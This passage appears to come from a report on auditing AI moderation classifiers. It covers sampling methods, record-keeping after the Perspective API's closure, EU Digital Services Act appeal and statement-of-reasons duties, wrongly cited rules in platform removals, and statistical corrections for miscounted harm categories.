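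The workers adopted the model's suggestions so often that the distribution of tags changed significantly. When Schroeder and colleagues treated the majority's tags as the correct answers, the model's measured performance was significantly higher than against tags from people who had worked alone. An audit can go wrong in the same way, because the classifier's label influences the answers the auditor uses to grade it.

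Carelessness probably doesn't explain the result. Workers given suggestions were no faster than the others, and the share who failed simple comprehension checks didn't change significantly. Those given suggestions were also more confident in their answers, so a reviewer's confidence isn't a safeguard.

The experiment concerned themes rather than harms, and trained moderators might resist suggestions better than crowdworkers do. But even without suggestions, people often disagreed about the themes, as they do about overlapping harm categories. A displayed label probably has the most influence on messages that could be either fraud or illegal trade, which are also the messages where an audit most needs an independent opinion.

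Permanently hiding the machine's label has a drawback, because people working alone overlook things. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on labelling texts by attributes of the speaker, annotators' original labels were usually right, with precision above 0.9 for eight of nine labels, but the annotators often missed about half of the texts to which a label applied. These figures come from texts chosen for disagreement, so the problem is probably smaller in ordinary work. The language model found some of the missed cases, such as an Italian speaker's remark that something didn't look vegetarian.

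The project addressed this by showing annotators the model's output only after they had made a first judgement. A moderation team can do the same and save both answers, using the first to test the classifier and the second to correct the record.

### Auditing one category

Suppose a classifier labelled 10,000 messages "fraud" last month. An auditor draws 100 of them at random, has reviewers read them without seeing any scores, and finds that 66 are fraud. The label's estimated precision is 66%. One standard formula for the 95% interval, the Wilson interval, is

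(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is 0.66, n is 100 and z is 1.96. This gives about 56% to 75%, so somewhere between 5,600 and 7,500 of the month's fraud labels are probably right.

That interval is narrow enough to reject a supplier's claim that the label is right 90% of the time, but too wide to show whether an update has raised precision from 62% to 70%. If the auditor read 400 messages and the same share were fraud, the interval would narrow to 61–70%.

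The reviewers should also record what the other 34 messages are. If 14 are illegal trade and 20 are harmless, the overall verdict is right for 80 of the 100. The company should then correct the category of the 14 and restore any of the 20 that it blocked. An audit that records only "fraud" or "not fraud" would put both groups under "not fraud".

The sample has to be random within one version of the model and taxonomy. Messages whose senders appealed are a poor substitute, because people probably appeal more often when a decision is wrong. The auditor also has to define what counts as a fraud flag. A message that scores 0.62 for fraud and 0.60 for illegal trade counts only as fraud if the audit uses the top label, but as both if it uses every category above the threshold.

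A sample of messages labelled "fraud" can't show how much fraud the classifier missed, however large the sample is. Some of the missed fraud will be among messages flagged under other labels, which need their own sample, and the rest is in the unflagged traffic. Suppose the classifier left a million messages unflagged. The audit result of 66 out of 100 is equally compatible with 0.1% and with 1% of them being fraud. At 0.1%, the classifier missed 1,000 cases there, and at 1% it missed 10,000, which is more than the roughly 6,600 it labelled correctly.

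A small random sample of unflagged messages can't rule out a large amount of missed fraud. If the auditor reads 100 and finds no fraud, the true share could still be as high as 3%, or 30,000 of the million messages. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the auditor would have to read about 3,000 messages without finding any fraud.

Category scores make the search more efficient. Suppose 20,000 of the unflagged messages have fraud scores between 0.2 and 0.5. The auditor reads 400 of these and finds 40 frauds, or 10%, which suggests about 2,000 among the 20,000. The auditor still needs to sample the other 980,000, because a classifier can give obvious fraud a very low score, but no longer relies on chance alone to find each kind of missed fraud. This works only if the company also logs scores for messages it doesn't flag.

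### The closure of the Perspective API

Records are harder to test if they depend on someone else's classifier. Perspective is a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, that scores comments for toxicity and five related attributes, such as threats and insults. News publishers have used it to moderate comments, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will shut down after December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw won't offer direct help moving to another tool.

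Suppose a publisher removed a comment in 2024 because Perspective gave it a toxicity score of 0.83. If the publisher kept the score and the threshold, an auditor in 2027 can still confirm that the score was above the threshold. If it kept the comment, people can still judge whether the comment broke the rules. But no outsider will be able to run Perspective again to check that the score was genuine. If the publisher saved only the toxicity score, the other five scores cannot be recovered.

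Running a text through Perspective again was already an unreliable check. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers or a changelog, so the same text could later get a different score. They also report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, which the published documentation didn't mention. If an insult came later in a long comment, a log with the full text and the score would make it look as if the model had assessed the insult. A record should therefore include the exact input the model scored, if the company can find that out.

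Hartmann and colleagues saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets between May and August 2026. Their archive contains all six scores and the time of each query, which is the closest available substitute for a version number. To protect privacy and respect licences, it contains identifiers instead of the texts, so researchers must find the originals elsewhere, and some may have disappeared. The archive is valuable for research on Perspective, but it can't replace a publisher's missing records, because the model may have scored the same comments differently in 2024.

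OpenAI's moderation service carries a similar risk, because the name "omni-moderation-latest" may refer to a different model next month. A company can keep its own copy of an open-weight classifier such as Iris Content Guard and run it years later. With Llama Guard, the company also has to save the prompt, because the taxonomy is part of it. Hartmann and colleagues observe that people track prompt versions no more carefully than they track model versions.

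### Logging and audit duties in the EU

As of December 2026, neither of the two main EU laws on the subject specifically requires a company to log every category score from an ordinary moderation classifier.

*From Reports to Reality* (2025) lists the main duties that the Digital Services Act places on online services that host users' content. Platforms must publish transparency reports (Articles 15, 24 and 42), give a statement of reasons for their moderation decisions (Article 17), and send those statements to a public database (Article 24). A platform can fulfil these duties without publishing the scores behind its decisions or stated reasons. The transparency reports must include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation, but an error rate for the verdict alone wouldn't show how often the category is wrong.

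Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) also requires an independent audit at least once a year, but only for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Nineteen providers published their first reports at the end of 2024, according to the DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). Zornetta (2026) considers the audits one of the law's most significant innovations, because outsiders have long been unable to verify what platforms disclose about themselves.

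The audits can cover category labels. Meta (2024) reported that its first audit called for more information in its transparency report, such as a breakdown of moderation measures by type of violation. Publishing that breakdown makes the labels more important but doesn't improve their accuracy. An auditor can confirm that the breakdown exists and matches the platform's database, but would have to read a sample of posts to check whether the types are right. KPMG (2026), which carries out many of these audits, found that results were improving but that content moderation and transparency reporting remained difficult.

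Auditors also depend on the companies they audit. Platforms choose and pay their own auditors, and the report that X (2025) published makes X responsible for keeping adequate records. According to the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), X replaced its first auditor, FTI Consulting, after a relatively critical report. The timing doesn't prove that the criticism was the reason, but it shows why auditors need access to raw scores and posts as well as the platform's summaries.

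The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and companies must generally keep the logs for at least six months. Apart from certain regulated products, a system is high-risk only if its intended purpose is on a list covering eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the list as exhaustive, and general content moderation isn't on it. A similar classifier intended for monitoring employees' behaviour could be high-risk, and adding a human reviewer wouldn't by itself change that. The logging rules won't apply to such a classifier until December 2, 2027, the date set by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

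That regulation also introduced a ban, in force since December 2, 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. If a system isn't intended for this but could foreseeably do it, the provider needs reasonable safeguards. The preamble mentions content classification as a possible safeguard and calls for safeguards that demonstrably work. A provider that relies on a guard model will find it hard to demonstrate this without records for those categories, so it has a reason to keep them now.

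The AI Office, which enforces parts of the Act for the Commission, can order companies it supervises to retain data it needs to assess compliance, but it can't use such an order to recover scores that a company never saved.

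## Appeals when the stated reason is wrong

A wrong reason is harder to correct once a company has given it to a user to explain the loss of a post or an account, because the user relies on it to decide what to argue against. If the mistake is only in an internal log, the company can correct it without telling anyone.

A removal can go wrong in two ways. The post may not break any rule, or the platform may name the wrong rule. That gives four combinations:

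| | Platform names the right rule | Platform names the wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| Removal justified | A scam removed as fraud | Unlicensed fireworks removed as fraud |
| Removal unjustified | A permitted nude photograph removed as nudity | A recipe for poppy-seed cake removed as self-harm |

A platform can identify the relevant rule but misapply it, and so remove a post that breaks no rule. The *Transparency Report* (2026) from Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms, describes such a case. A Czech photographer asked the centre to review Meta's removal of an artistic nude. Meta's nudity policy was the relevant one, but the photographer had blurred the nipples as that policy requires. The centre recommended restoring the picture for adults only, and Meta did so.

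When a removal is unjustified, the platform should restore the post, whichever rule it named. The fireworks listing is harder to resolve. The platform removed it for fraud, but the seller would have delivered what he advertised. He had no licence, though, so the listing still broke a rule. If he proves on appeal that he is honest, he has refuted the stated reason without showing that the listing should be restored.

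Such cases could be common. In the earlier example of 1,000 flagged messages, 270 had the label "illegal trade". If all 270 senders appealed and the reviewers made no mistakes, the 50 who had sent harmless messages would get them back. Of the 220 who lost, 120 would have received the wrong reason, because their messages were fraud.

### What depends on the label

Removal is often only part of the penalty. In one case before the Oversight Board, a body that Meta created to review its moderation decisions, a reviewer found that an image with two slurs broke the rule on hateful conduct. Meta removed the image and put a "standard strike" on the user's record. If a platform suspends accounts for fraud but only warns people for illegal trade, a fireworks seller wrongly flagged for fraud loses his account, even though the removal itself was right.

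Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to warn and then suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. When deciding whether to suspend someone, a platform has to consider how serious the misuse was, including what kind of illegal content the person posted. Many wrong labels in the person's history would distort that judgement.

A label can also affect whether the police hear about a post. Under Article 18, a hosting service that becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety must promptly inform the authorities. The duty depends on the information, not the classifier's category, but a company with millions of flagged posts will probably use categories to choose which ones to check. A death threat labelled as an insult might then go unreported. The opposite error could expose an innocent person. Husovec (2024)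 points out in *Principles of the Digital Services Act* that a report can give the police a user's identity before they have started any procedure of their own.

Platforms may also use the category to decide who reviews a post, and how soon. One Oversight Board case concerned a post that mocked a woman's serious injuries. A user reported it three times under Facebook's rule on violence and incitement, but nobody reviewed the reports within 48 hours, so the system closed them automatically. The post stayed up for nearly two years, until Meta removed it under the rule on bullying and harassment. The category may not have caused the delay, because reports under the bullying rule might also have expired. In another case, about a cartoon celebrating the expulsion of ethnic Serbs from the Croatian town of Knin, the Oversight Board criticised Meta for never sending the post to its specialised teams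 despite many reviews. A wrong category could also keep a post from reaching those teams.

Some labels close off an outside appeal. Appeals Centre Europe doesn't accept disputes about impersonation, hacked accounts, copyright or child sexual abuse material, so the owner of a parody account suspended for "impersonation" would have to try another body or a court. The ODS Network, an association of dispute settlement bodies, complains that some platforms have kept thousands of cases out of the system by classing them as user "behaviour" rather than content.

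Finally, the label determines what the person tries to prove. The fireworks seller would answer a charge of fraud with delivery receipts and statements from satisfied customers. He would need a licence, or an argument that his fireworks don't require one, to answer a charge of illegal trade. If he has a valid licence but the platform accuses him only of fraud, he may not think to send it.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

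In the final text from the Council of the EU, Article 17 of the act requires hosting services to give affected users a "clear and specific statement of reasons". The requirement applies to removals, reduced visibility, lost payments and suspended accounts, whether the platform bases its decision on the law or on its own terms. It has exceptions, such as deceptive high-volume commercial content, mainly spam.

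The statement must include the facts the platform relied on and, where applicable, its use of automation. It must also name the legal or contractual ground "relied on" and explain why the platform thinks the content breaches it. The information must be as precise as reasonably possible and allow the user to appeal effectively.

If an automated system removed the fireworks listing as fraud, fraud was the ground relied on, even though the seller wasn't defrauding anyone. Article 17 therefore seems to guarantee that the seller is told the reason actually used, even if that reason is wrong.

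The duty to explain is a better safeguard against wrong labels. A platform would struggle to explain why offering fireworks without a licence is fraud, but a template that only repeats the fraud policy would hide the mistake. *Beschwerde Moderationsentscheidungen gegen Facebook Art. 17 und 24 DSA* (2025), a complaint against Facebook by the German civil rights group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, argues that a statement of reasons must contain enough factual detail for users to understand the basis of the decision. If regulators accept that argument, platforms will find it harder to rely on a category name and a standard paragraph.

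Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. It exempts most small companies. The platform can't decide complaints by automation alone, and qualified staff must supervise the process. The platform must reverse its original decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds to conclude that the content is neither illegal nor against its terms, or if it shows that the user's conduct "does not warrant the measure taken".

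The fireworks listing fails the content part of that test because it breaks the platform's terms, though not the term cited in the notice. The seller therefore can't get it restored just by proving that it wasn't fraud. But he may be able to get his account suspension reversed. If the platform suspended him because it thought he was a fraudster, and wouldn't have done so for a licensing offence, his conduct doesn't warrant the suspension. On this reading, the platform can leave the listing down but has to restore the account. Husovec likewise reads the article as allowing full review, including review of whether a remedy is disproportionate.

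The platform must also give a reasoned decision on the complaint. Husovec thinks the content requirements of Article 17 probably apply here by analogy, and that the platform should at least respond properly to the objections raised. If so, when a user complains "this wasn't fraud", the platform can't just reply "we reviewed your post and confirmed our decision", but has to defend the fraud finding or replace it.

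Under Article 21, users can take the dispute to a certified outside body, with or without an internal complaint first. The body's decision isn't binding, but the platform has to engage in good faith. The platform may refuse if a dispute about the same content and the same grounds has already been resolved. If an outside body has resolved a dispute over the fraud allegation and the platform then changes its reason to illegal trade, the platform can't use that exception to refuse a second dispute, because the grounds are different.

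If the body decides in the user's favour, the platform must pay the body's fees and reimburse the user's reasonable expenses. The article doesn't specify whether a decision that upholds the removal but corrects the reason counts as being in the user's favour.

### Appeal figures

According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. Outside bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok that they closed in the first half of 2025.

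Appeals Centre Europe's results need more careful interpretation, because most of its decisions against platforms are procedural. Its *Transparency Report* (2025) describes how it began issuing "default decisions" in the user's favour when a platform didn't supply the content. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that users won more than three-quarters of the roughly 1,500 decisions in that first report, but that about two-thirds of these wins were defaults.

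Defaults also dominate the second report, which covers April 2025 to March 2026 and partly overlaps with the first. Of more than 10,200 decisions, 7,378 were defaults. They contain no information about whether the verdict or the reason was right, because nobody at the centre saw the content. In the 2,907 cases that it did review, the centre disagreed with the platform 59% of the time:

| What the user challenged | Cases reviewed | Platform overturned |
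|---|---|---|
| Removal of content | nearly 600 | 52% |
| A decision to leave content up | over 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspension of an account | fewer than 150 | 35% |

User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, has an even higher rate. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that the body didn't uphold the platform's decision in 84.4% of concluded proceedings, and in 72.1% of those with a substantive legal review. Two of the five authors work for User Rights. In 35.8% of completed cases the platform changed its own decision at the start, so nobody had to rule on the original reason.

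None of these figures separates wrong verdicts from wrong reasons. When Appeals Centre Europe reviews a case, it either upholds the platform's decision or overturns it. It upheld 285 removals on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, but its report doesn't show how often the platform had cited the wrong rule in those cases.

The centre breaks its results down by policy area. It overturned 65% of removals under rules on restricted goods and services, 58% under rules on fraud and 45% under rules on hate speech. The remaining percentages don't measure the accuracy of each label, because a removal can be upheld under a different rule and people who appeal aren't a random sample of those whose posts were removed. Some of the samples are also small, with only 33 reviewed removals for fraud.

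In the example of 1,000 messages, reversal rates would hide a large difference in how often the stated reason is wrong. If everyone appealed and reviewers made no mistakes, the platform would reverse 21% of the removals labelled "fraud" and 19% of those labelled "illegal trade", so the two labels would look about equally reliable. But among the removals it upheld, the reason would be wrong for 17% of those labelled "fraud" and 55% of those labelled "illegal trade".

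The gap in the statistics is partly due to the law. Article 15 requires platforms to publish the number of complaints, the basis for them, the decisions taken and the number of reversals, but not the number of cases in which the removal was upheld for a different reason. A platform could add that count with little extra work if its reviewers already record which rule they applied. If even 5% of the roughly 115 million appealed decisions that weren't reversed were such cases, nearly six million posts or accounts would have stayed down for a reason other than the one the user was given.

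### When Meta named the wrong rule, or none

The clearest published example is a Facebook comment based on the "two buttons" meme, in which a sweating character can't decide which button to press. The user had replaced the character's face with a Turkish flag and labeled the buttons with two claims, that the Armenian genocide never happened and that the Armenians deserved it. According to the Oversight Board, one moderator thought the comment broke the rule on hate speech, and another thought it broke a rule on cruel and insensitive content. Facebook removed it as cruel and insensitive and gave the user that reason.

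When the user appealed, Facebook decided that it should have cited the hate speech rule instead. It kept the comment down and didn't tell the user about the change. The Oversight Board later overturned the removal, and most of its members thought Facebook's exception for satire applied. That exception was part of the hate speech rule, but it was missing from the public version, and the user didn't know Facebook was applying that rule. The Board recommended publishing the exception and giving users another chance to appeal whenever Facebook switches to a different rule.

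Facebook mistakenly believed that this removal was justified and that it had only cited the wrong rule. A company that changes its reason during an appeal may be confident in the outcome only because it hasn't heard the argument against the new reason.

A second case is closer to the fireworks. The Oversight Board upheld the removal of a post containing a slur about national origin. Facebook had told the user that the post broke the hate speech rule, but not that a particular word was the problem. The Board thought this could lead to the mistaken belief that Facebook was suppressing an opinion. The stated reason was correct but too broad. In a third case, about a quotation attributed to the Nazi propagandist Joseph Goebbels, Facebook apparently didn't tell the user which rule the post had broken. The Board restored the post and repeated its advice that Facebook should always tell users the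 specific rule.

These cases show that a wrong or vague reason can survive an internal appeal, but not how often Meta names the wrong rule, because the Board hears only a tiny, deliberately chosen fraction of appeals.

### Should a correct removal stand?

The argument for letting the removal stand is that moderation is meant to keep prohibited content off the platform, and unlicensed fireworks are prohibited even if the platform named the wrong category in its notice. This is a convincing reason to remove the listing, but it doesn't justify a suspension that the platform imposed because it believed the seller was a fraudster.

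The next premise is that an appeal corrects the original mistake because the reviewer looks at the content afresh. Some reviewers do. International Media Support, a non-profit, complained to Appeals Centre Europe about an altered news video that TikTok had left up, and its complaint cited TikTok's misinformation policy. The centre found that the video instead broke TikTok's policy on AI-generated content, and overturned TikTok's decision on that ground.

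Internal review isn't always so independent. In one Oversight Board case, a classifier flagged a post condemning men's violence against women as possible hate speech. Two reviewers removed it, and the same two then upheld the removal at different levels of review. Meta admitted the error only after the Board selected the case. The image with two slurs was one of several in a post, and the first reviewer could see only the one that the automated system had picked out. Labels can also bias reviewers, as Schroeder and colleagues found when crowdworkers adopted a model's suggested tags. The premise therefore holds for only some appeals, and a platform that relies on it ought to show that its reviewers read the whole post before seeing the label.

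A reviewer who looks at the content afresh can correct a misreading of the post, but won't know facts that the user had no reason to mention. For example, the reviewer can see a seller's listing but not the seller's licence.

Restoring the listing only to remove it again an hour later would help nobody, and it could do harm if the content were a death threat. That is a good reason not to restore it automatically, but it doesn't justify leaving the wrong explanation in place.

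The opposing argument is that people have a right to an effective appeal, and they can't contest a rule they don't know about. Article 17 supports that right by requiring reasons that make an effective appeal possible. Husovec similarly argues that users whose reports a platform rejects could hardly make proper use of an appeal without an explanation.

The missing rule matters most when the rules have different exceptions, as with satire, or depend on different facts, as with the licence. It matters much less when the same defence applies under both rules. If someone stole the seller's account and posted the listing, the seller would say so whether the stated reason was "fraud" or "illegal trade".

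Naming the wrong rule can be worse than naming none. If the notice wrongly cites fraud, the seller may use his whole appeal to dispute that charge, when he might have addressed several possible violations if no rule had been named.

The wrong reason alone doesn't require the platform to restore the listing. The seller lost the chance to answer the real charge, and the platform can give him that chance while the listing stays offline. Husovec infers from the duty to reverse mistakes that platforms should at first only disable disputed content, and delete it once the internal appeal period ends. A corrected notice with a new appeal period fits that arrangement well.

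It is therefore better to uphold the removal and redo everything that depended on the label. The platform should keep the listing offline, tell the seller that the rule on illegal trade applies, recalculate the penalty under that rule and let him appeal again. A short correction is enough if the wrong reason didn't affect the penalty or what the person could have argued.

A platform that can always substitute another rule on appeal has little reason to get the first one right, and it could wear users down by moving from rule to rule. One remedy is to allow only one substitution per appeal and restore the content if the second reason also fails, unless the content is dangerous. Publishing the number of substitutions would also reveal whether a platform relies on them.

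### Two comparisons from US law

US courts have faced the same question, and their answer depends on whose decision they are reviewing. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the Supreme Court reviewed an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. The managers of a utility holding company had bought its preferred stock during a reorganisation. The commission refused to let them convert those shares on the same terms as other holders, saying that established court decisions on managers' duties forbade it.

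The Court concluded that those decisions didn't go so far. The commission's lawyers argued that its experience of reorganisations could support the order, but the Court refused to uphold it on a ground the commission hadn't used when it made the decision, and sent the case back. The commission then reached the same result for new reasons, which it had to take responsibility for, and the Court upheld that decision in 1947.

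The 1943 opinion left in place a different rule for appeals from lower courts. An appeal court affirms a correct result even if the lower court gave the wrong reason, because sending the case back just for the judge to repeat the same order would be wasteful. The rules differ because an appeal court has the power to settle a point of law itself, but not to make a policy choice that Congress gave to an agency or to decide a disputed fact that belongs to a jury.

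Neither rule binds a social media platform, but the distinction is helpful. A platform's internal reviewer has authority to apply any of its rules, so the reviewer can replace "fraud" with "illegal trade" as long as the seller can respond. Substituting a reason is harder for an outside dispute body. The body can easily decide that a listing lacks a required licence, but applying a vague rule, such as a ban on "unethical" content, would mean making a judgement that the platform never made. In that case, the body would do better to reject the stated reason and ask the platform whether it wants to rely on another.

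The second comparison is the duty to explain a refusal of credit. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lenders must give rejected applicants the specific reasons. Congress added this duty to the statute in 1976, so a regulator can't abolish it by withdrawing guidance. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, it isn't enough for a lender to say that the applicant's credit score was too low. According to the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

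By that standard, "our system gave your post a harm score of 0.8" is not a reason. A category that a model generates after reaching its verdict is not a reason either, unless the category contributed to the verdict. If fraud and illegal trade both crossed the threshold, the notice should probably mention both.

A lender's reason, such as a short employment history, is accurate if it reflects how the scoring worked. The comparison with moderation is limited because the reason in a moderation notice is also an accusation that someone broke a rule, and that accusation has to be true.

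### Wording an uncertain reason

A platform that isn't sure of the category has several alternatives to naming the top label as though it were certain:

| Approach | Possible wording for the fireworks | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Broader category | "We removed this listing because we don't allow deceptive or prohibited sales." | The seller may not know whether to defend his honesty or his goods |
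| Several candidates | "Our automated system flagged this listing as possible fraud or illegal trade. Nobody has read it yet." | The seller has to answer two charges |
| Human confirmation | "A reviewer read this listing and found that you offer fireworks without the required licence." | Slower and more expensive |

A notice that names a broader category is more often correct. In the example of 1,000 messages, "deceptive or prohibited sales" would be correct for all 800 harmful messages, including the 220 that the classifier mislabeled. The notice would still be wrong for the 200 harmless messages, whatever category it named.

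A broad reason gives the user less to use in an appeal, as the slur case shows. It may also fall short of Article 17, which requires reasons to be as precise as reasonably possible. A platform can argue that its classifier can't support a narrower category, but if a person could identify the exact rule in 20 seconds, the platform will find it hard to claim that more precision wasn't reasonably possible, at least for serious penalties.

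Listing several candidate categories preserves more detail, and an experiment suggests it can also protect people from the machine's mistakes. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) studied 450 people in Germany who reported illegal posts on a mock social network. Each person saw ten harmless posts and two that broke German criminal law on banned symbols, incitement, hate speech or drug sales. For each illegal post, they had to choose the legal category and explain their choice.

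A third of the participants worked without AI, a third saw one suggested category with a short rationale, and the rest saw arguments for and against several categories, with none selected in advance. Participants with AI help received correct advice on one illegal post and wrong advice on the other. For the group that saw several categories, wrong advice meant that the incorrect category came with stronger arguments than the others.

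| | One suggestion | Arguments for several categories |
|---|---|---|
| Right category when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Right category when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The arguments' 28-point advantage when the AI was wrong is large. Their disadvantage of about five points when it was right wasn't statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a modest loss of accuracy. Whether the arguments help overall therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the figures in the table carried over exactly, one suggestion would be better only if the AI was wrong less than about 14% of the time.

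Some of the wrong suggestions were close to the correct category, such as incitement instead of hate speech, while others were too broad or legally irrelevant. The close ones were the most harmful, presumably because they were plausible, and the arguments for several categories helped most against them. This is encouraging for safety classifiers, which often confuse neighbouring categories such as fraud and illegal trade.

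But the participants were reporting other people's posts. Somebody appealing the removal of their own post has more at stake and may read the arguments differently. The format also didn't improve the explanations people wrote, which matters because an appeal usually requires a written argument. It might help the fireworks seller recognise that the real issue is his licence without helping him argue his case well. It also didn't make people more restrained. When the AI suggested an overly broad category, 92% of those who saw several categories chose a severe measure such as removal, against 81% of those who saw one, although this difference could be due to chance.

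A list of candidate categories also needs a limit, or a cautious platform will name every rule it has. The list could include only categories that crossed their thresholds, and no more than two or three. The notice should leave out uncalibrated scores, since figures like "62% fraud, 60% illegal trade" look more precise than they are.

It is best to have a person confirm the category when the consequences are serious, such as before a platform suspends an account or reports someone to the police. Human review may not be worth the cost for an ordinary removal with no further penalty, and a platform could reserve it for posts whose most likely categories carry different penalties.

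Article 17 requires the statement of reasons no later than the start of the restriction, so a platform that removes a suspected scam within seconds can't wait a day for a reviewer before giving a reason. It can immediately send a notice that lists the rules the post may have broken and discloses the use of automation, then send a corrected notice once someone has read the post. The seller's six months to appeal should run from the corrected notice, because he won't know to look for his licence until he receives it.

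## Counting harms by category from unreliable labels

Correcting a notice fixes one label for one person, but companies also count their labels, and the totals influence decisions that affect many people. If the number of posts labelled "fraud" halves, a manager may move reviewers to another team, the policy staff may drop a planned rule on fake shops, and the company will announce the fall in its next public report.

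In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that went to posts that break a given policy. Pinterest uses these estimates to set goals and to judge whether a policy or product change worked, and an on-call employee gets an alert when a weekly figure moves by more than a set amount.

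Wrong labels cancel out in the total for fraud only if the classifier misses the same number of frauds as the number of other messages it wrongly calls fraud. Both numbers change with the traffic.

### A fall that the labels hide

Take the 800 harmful messages from the earlier example, and suppose that the platform gets 800 every month. The classifier labels 80% of fraud as "fraud" and the rest as "illegal trade". It labels 50% of illegal trade correctly and the other half as "fraud". These rates stay the same in both months, and only the mix of messages changes:

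| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True fraud | 600 | 300 | −50% |
| Labelled "fraud" | 580 | 490 | −16% |
| True illegal trade | 200 | 500 | +150% |
| Labelled "illegal trade" | 220 | 310 | +41% |

In month 1 the errors nearly cancel. The fraud total misses 120 frauds and includes 100 cases of illegal trade, so it is only 20 too low, even though 220 of the 800 labels are wrong. Someone who checked only the total would probably approve it. In month 2 the fraud total misses 60 frauds and includes 250 cases of illegal trade, so it is 190 too high. A manager would conclude that fraud is still the bigger problem, even though there are now many more cases of illegal trade.

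### Correcting a total with known error rates

If the company knows the two rates, it can work backwards from the labels. Let t be the true share of fraud and m the share labelled "fraud". Then

m = 0.8t + 0.5(1 − t) = 0.5 + 0.3t,

which rearranges to

t = (m − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.5).

In month 2, m = 490/800 = 0.6125, so t = 0.1125/0.3 = 0.375. That is 300 of the 800 messages, which matches the true number. The same formula gives 600 for month 1.

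The general formula is t = (m − f) / (r − f), where r is the share of fraud that the classifier labels "fraud" and f is the share of everything else that it labels "fraud". Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, and medical researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The correction matters most for rare harms. Suppose 0.1% of views go to posts that break a policy, and the labelling model catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The measured figure would be 0.19%, almost double the true figure. Dobi and colleagues recommend applying the correction once f reaches about a tenth of the measured figure. They are also suspicious of sudden rises, because label errors mostly inflate the figures for rare harms. After an alert, Pinterest reruns the labelling on the same posts and has experts check the ones that influenced the estimate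 most.

The corrected estimate is less precise, because dividing by 0.3 multiplies any sampling error in m by about 3.3. Even if the rates are exactly 80% and 50% on average, chance affects how many labels the classifier gets right in a particular month. In month 2 the labelled total would usually be within about 26 of 490, so the corrected total would usually be within about 86 of 300. The rates are also estimates. If the company had measured each on 100 checked messages, the 95% range for month 2 would be roughly 100 to 500.

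The formula can also give impossible answers. If the classifier labelled fewer than half of the messages "fraud", the corrected share would be negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to estimate how often reviews of scientific papers make similar points, sets negative results to zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a worse failure, which no adjustment to the count could have fixed, in which an AI judge flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

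The biggest danger is that the error rates change. Suppose fraud stays at 600 in month 2, but fraudsters adopt new wording and the classifier now labels only 60% of their messages "fraud". The labelled total falls from 580 to 460. The company, still using the old rates, calculates (0.575 − 0.5)/0.3 = 0.25 and reports 200 frauds. The correction has turned a false fall of 21% into one of 67%.

### The matrix form for many categories

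With more than two categories, the company needs to know how often each kind of harm gets each label. Let A be the matrix of those rates, in which the entry in row i and column j is the share of category j that the classifier labels i. If m and t are now columns listing the labelled and true shares of every category, then

m = At, and so t = A⁻¹m.

In the two-month example, the rows of A are (0.8, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.5). Inverting the matrix and applying it to the totals for month 2 gives

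fraud = (0.5 × 490 − 0.5 × 310) / 0.3 = 300,

illegal trade = (0.8 × 310 − 0.2 × 490) / 0.3 = 500.

Applying the simpler formula to one category at a time is unreliable because f depends on what the other messages are. Suppose a later month has 300 frauds, 250 cases of illegal trade and 250 messages about self-harm. The classifier labels 240 of the frauds, 125 of the illegal trade cases and none of the self-harm messages "fraud", for a total of 365. With f still set at 0.5, the formula gives minus 117 frauds, although the classifier treats fraud and illegal trade exactly as before.

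The full matrix avoids this problem but takes a lot of labelling. For a classifier with 14 categories, the matrix also needs a row for the label "safe" and a column for harmless messages, because the classifier misses some harm and raises some false alarms. That makes 210 separate rates to estimate, many of them for rare harms.

The matrix also works worst when categories overlap, which is when people most need it. If the classifier labelled 80% of fraud and 70% of illegal trade as "fraud", the correction would multiply sampling errors by ten. If the two percentages were equal, the labels would give no information about the mix of the two, and the matrix would have no inverse. A company in that position can still report a combined total for "fraud or illegal trade", which is right in both months of the example.

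### Adding up calibrated probabilities

Another method is to add up each message's probability of being fraud. Suppose the company checks its labels in month 1 and finds that 82.8% of the messages labelled "fraud" are fraud (480 of 580), as are 54.5% of those labelled "illegal trade" (120 of 220). These are calibrated probabilities for month 1, and they add up to 600. If the company uses the same probabilities in month 2, it gets

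490 × 0.828 + 310 × 0.545 ≈ 575.

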